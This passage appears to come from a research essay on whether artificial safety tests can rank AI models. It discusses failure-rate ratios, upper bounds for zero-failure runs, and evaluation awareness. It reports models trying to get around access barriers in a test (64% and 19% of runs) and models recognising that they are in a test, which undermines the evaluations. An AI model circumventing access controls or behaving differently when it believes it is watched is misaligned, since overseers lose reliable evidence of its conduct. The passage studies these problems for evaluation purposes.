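People often defend hard tests by arguing that they need only show which of two models is safer. If both models' failure rates differ between test and deployment by the same factor, the ratio of one model's rate to the other's is the same in both settings. As described earlier, rankings from WildChat replays and from Petri agree closely, which is some evidence that such comparisons can work even when the scenarios are artificial.

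The comparison can also be right when the models' biases differ, if the difference between their tested rates is large. In OpenAI's test with access barriers, Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra's k would have to be more than 3.4 times Sol's for Astra to be worse in the corresponding real situations. If a model never failed in testing, multiplying its rate by any k still gives zero, so the calculation should start from an upper limit instead. For 100 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3%.

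There are good reasons to doubt that Sol and Astra have the same k. Transformer reports that Astra verbalized much more evaluation awareness than Sol, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests "somewhat useless". The investigation of Mythos 5 left Astra out of one comparison because it too often recognized that it was in a simulation. Awareness also differed between Anthropic's models. In tests by Souly and colleagues with reasoning turned on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The opposite changes for GPT-5.5 and the Claude models in more realistic audits are a more direct warning against assuming the same k, because they involve behavior as well as awareness.

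Even when k is the same for both models, correcting for it can reverse their ranking if it applies only to some contexts. Suppose model A's estimated failure rate in deployment is 0.12%, with 0.10 percentage points from failures under pressure and 0.02 from ordinary prompts. Model B's is 0.09%, with 0.03 points from pressure and 0.06 from ordinary prompts, so B looks safer. If the test overstates failures under pressure so that k is 0.3 there for both models, A's rate falls to 0.05% and B's to 0.069%, which makes A safer.
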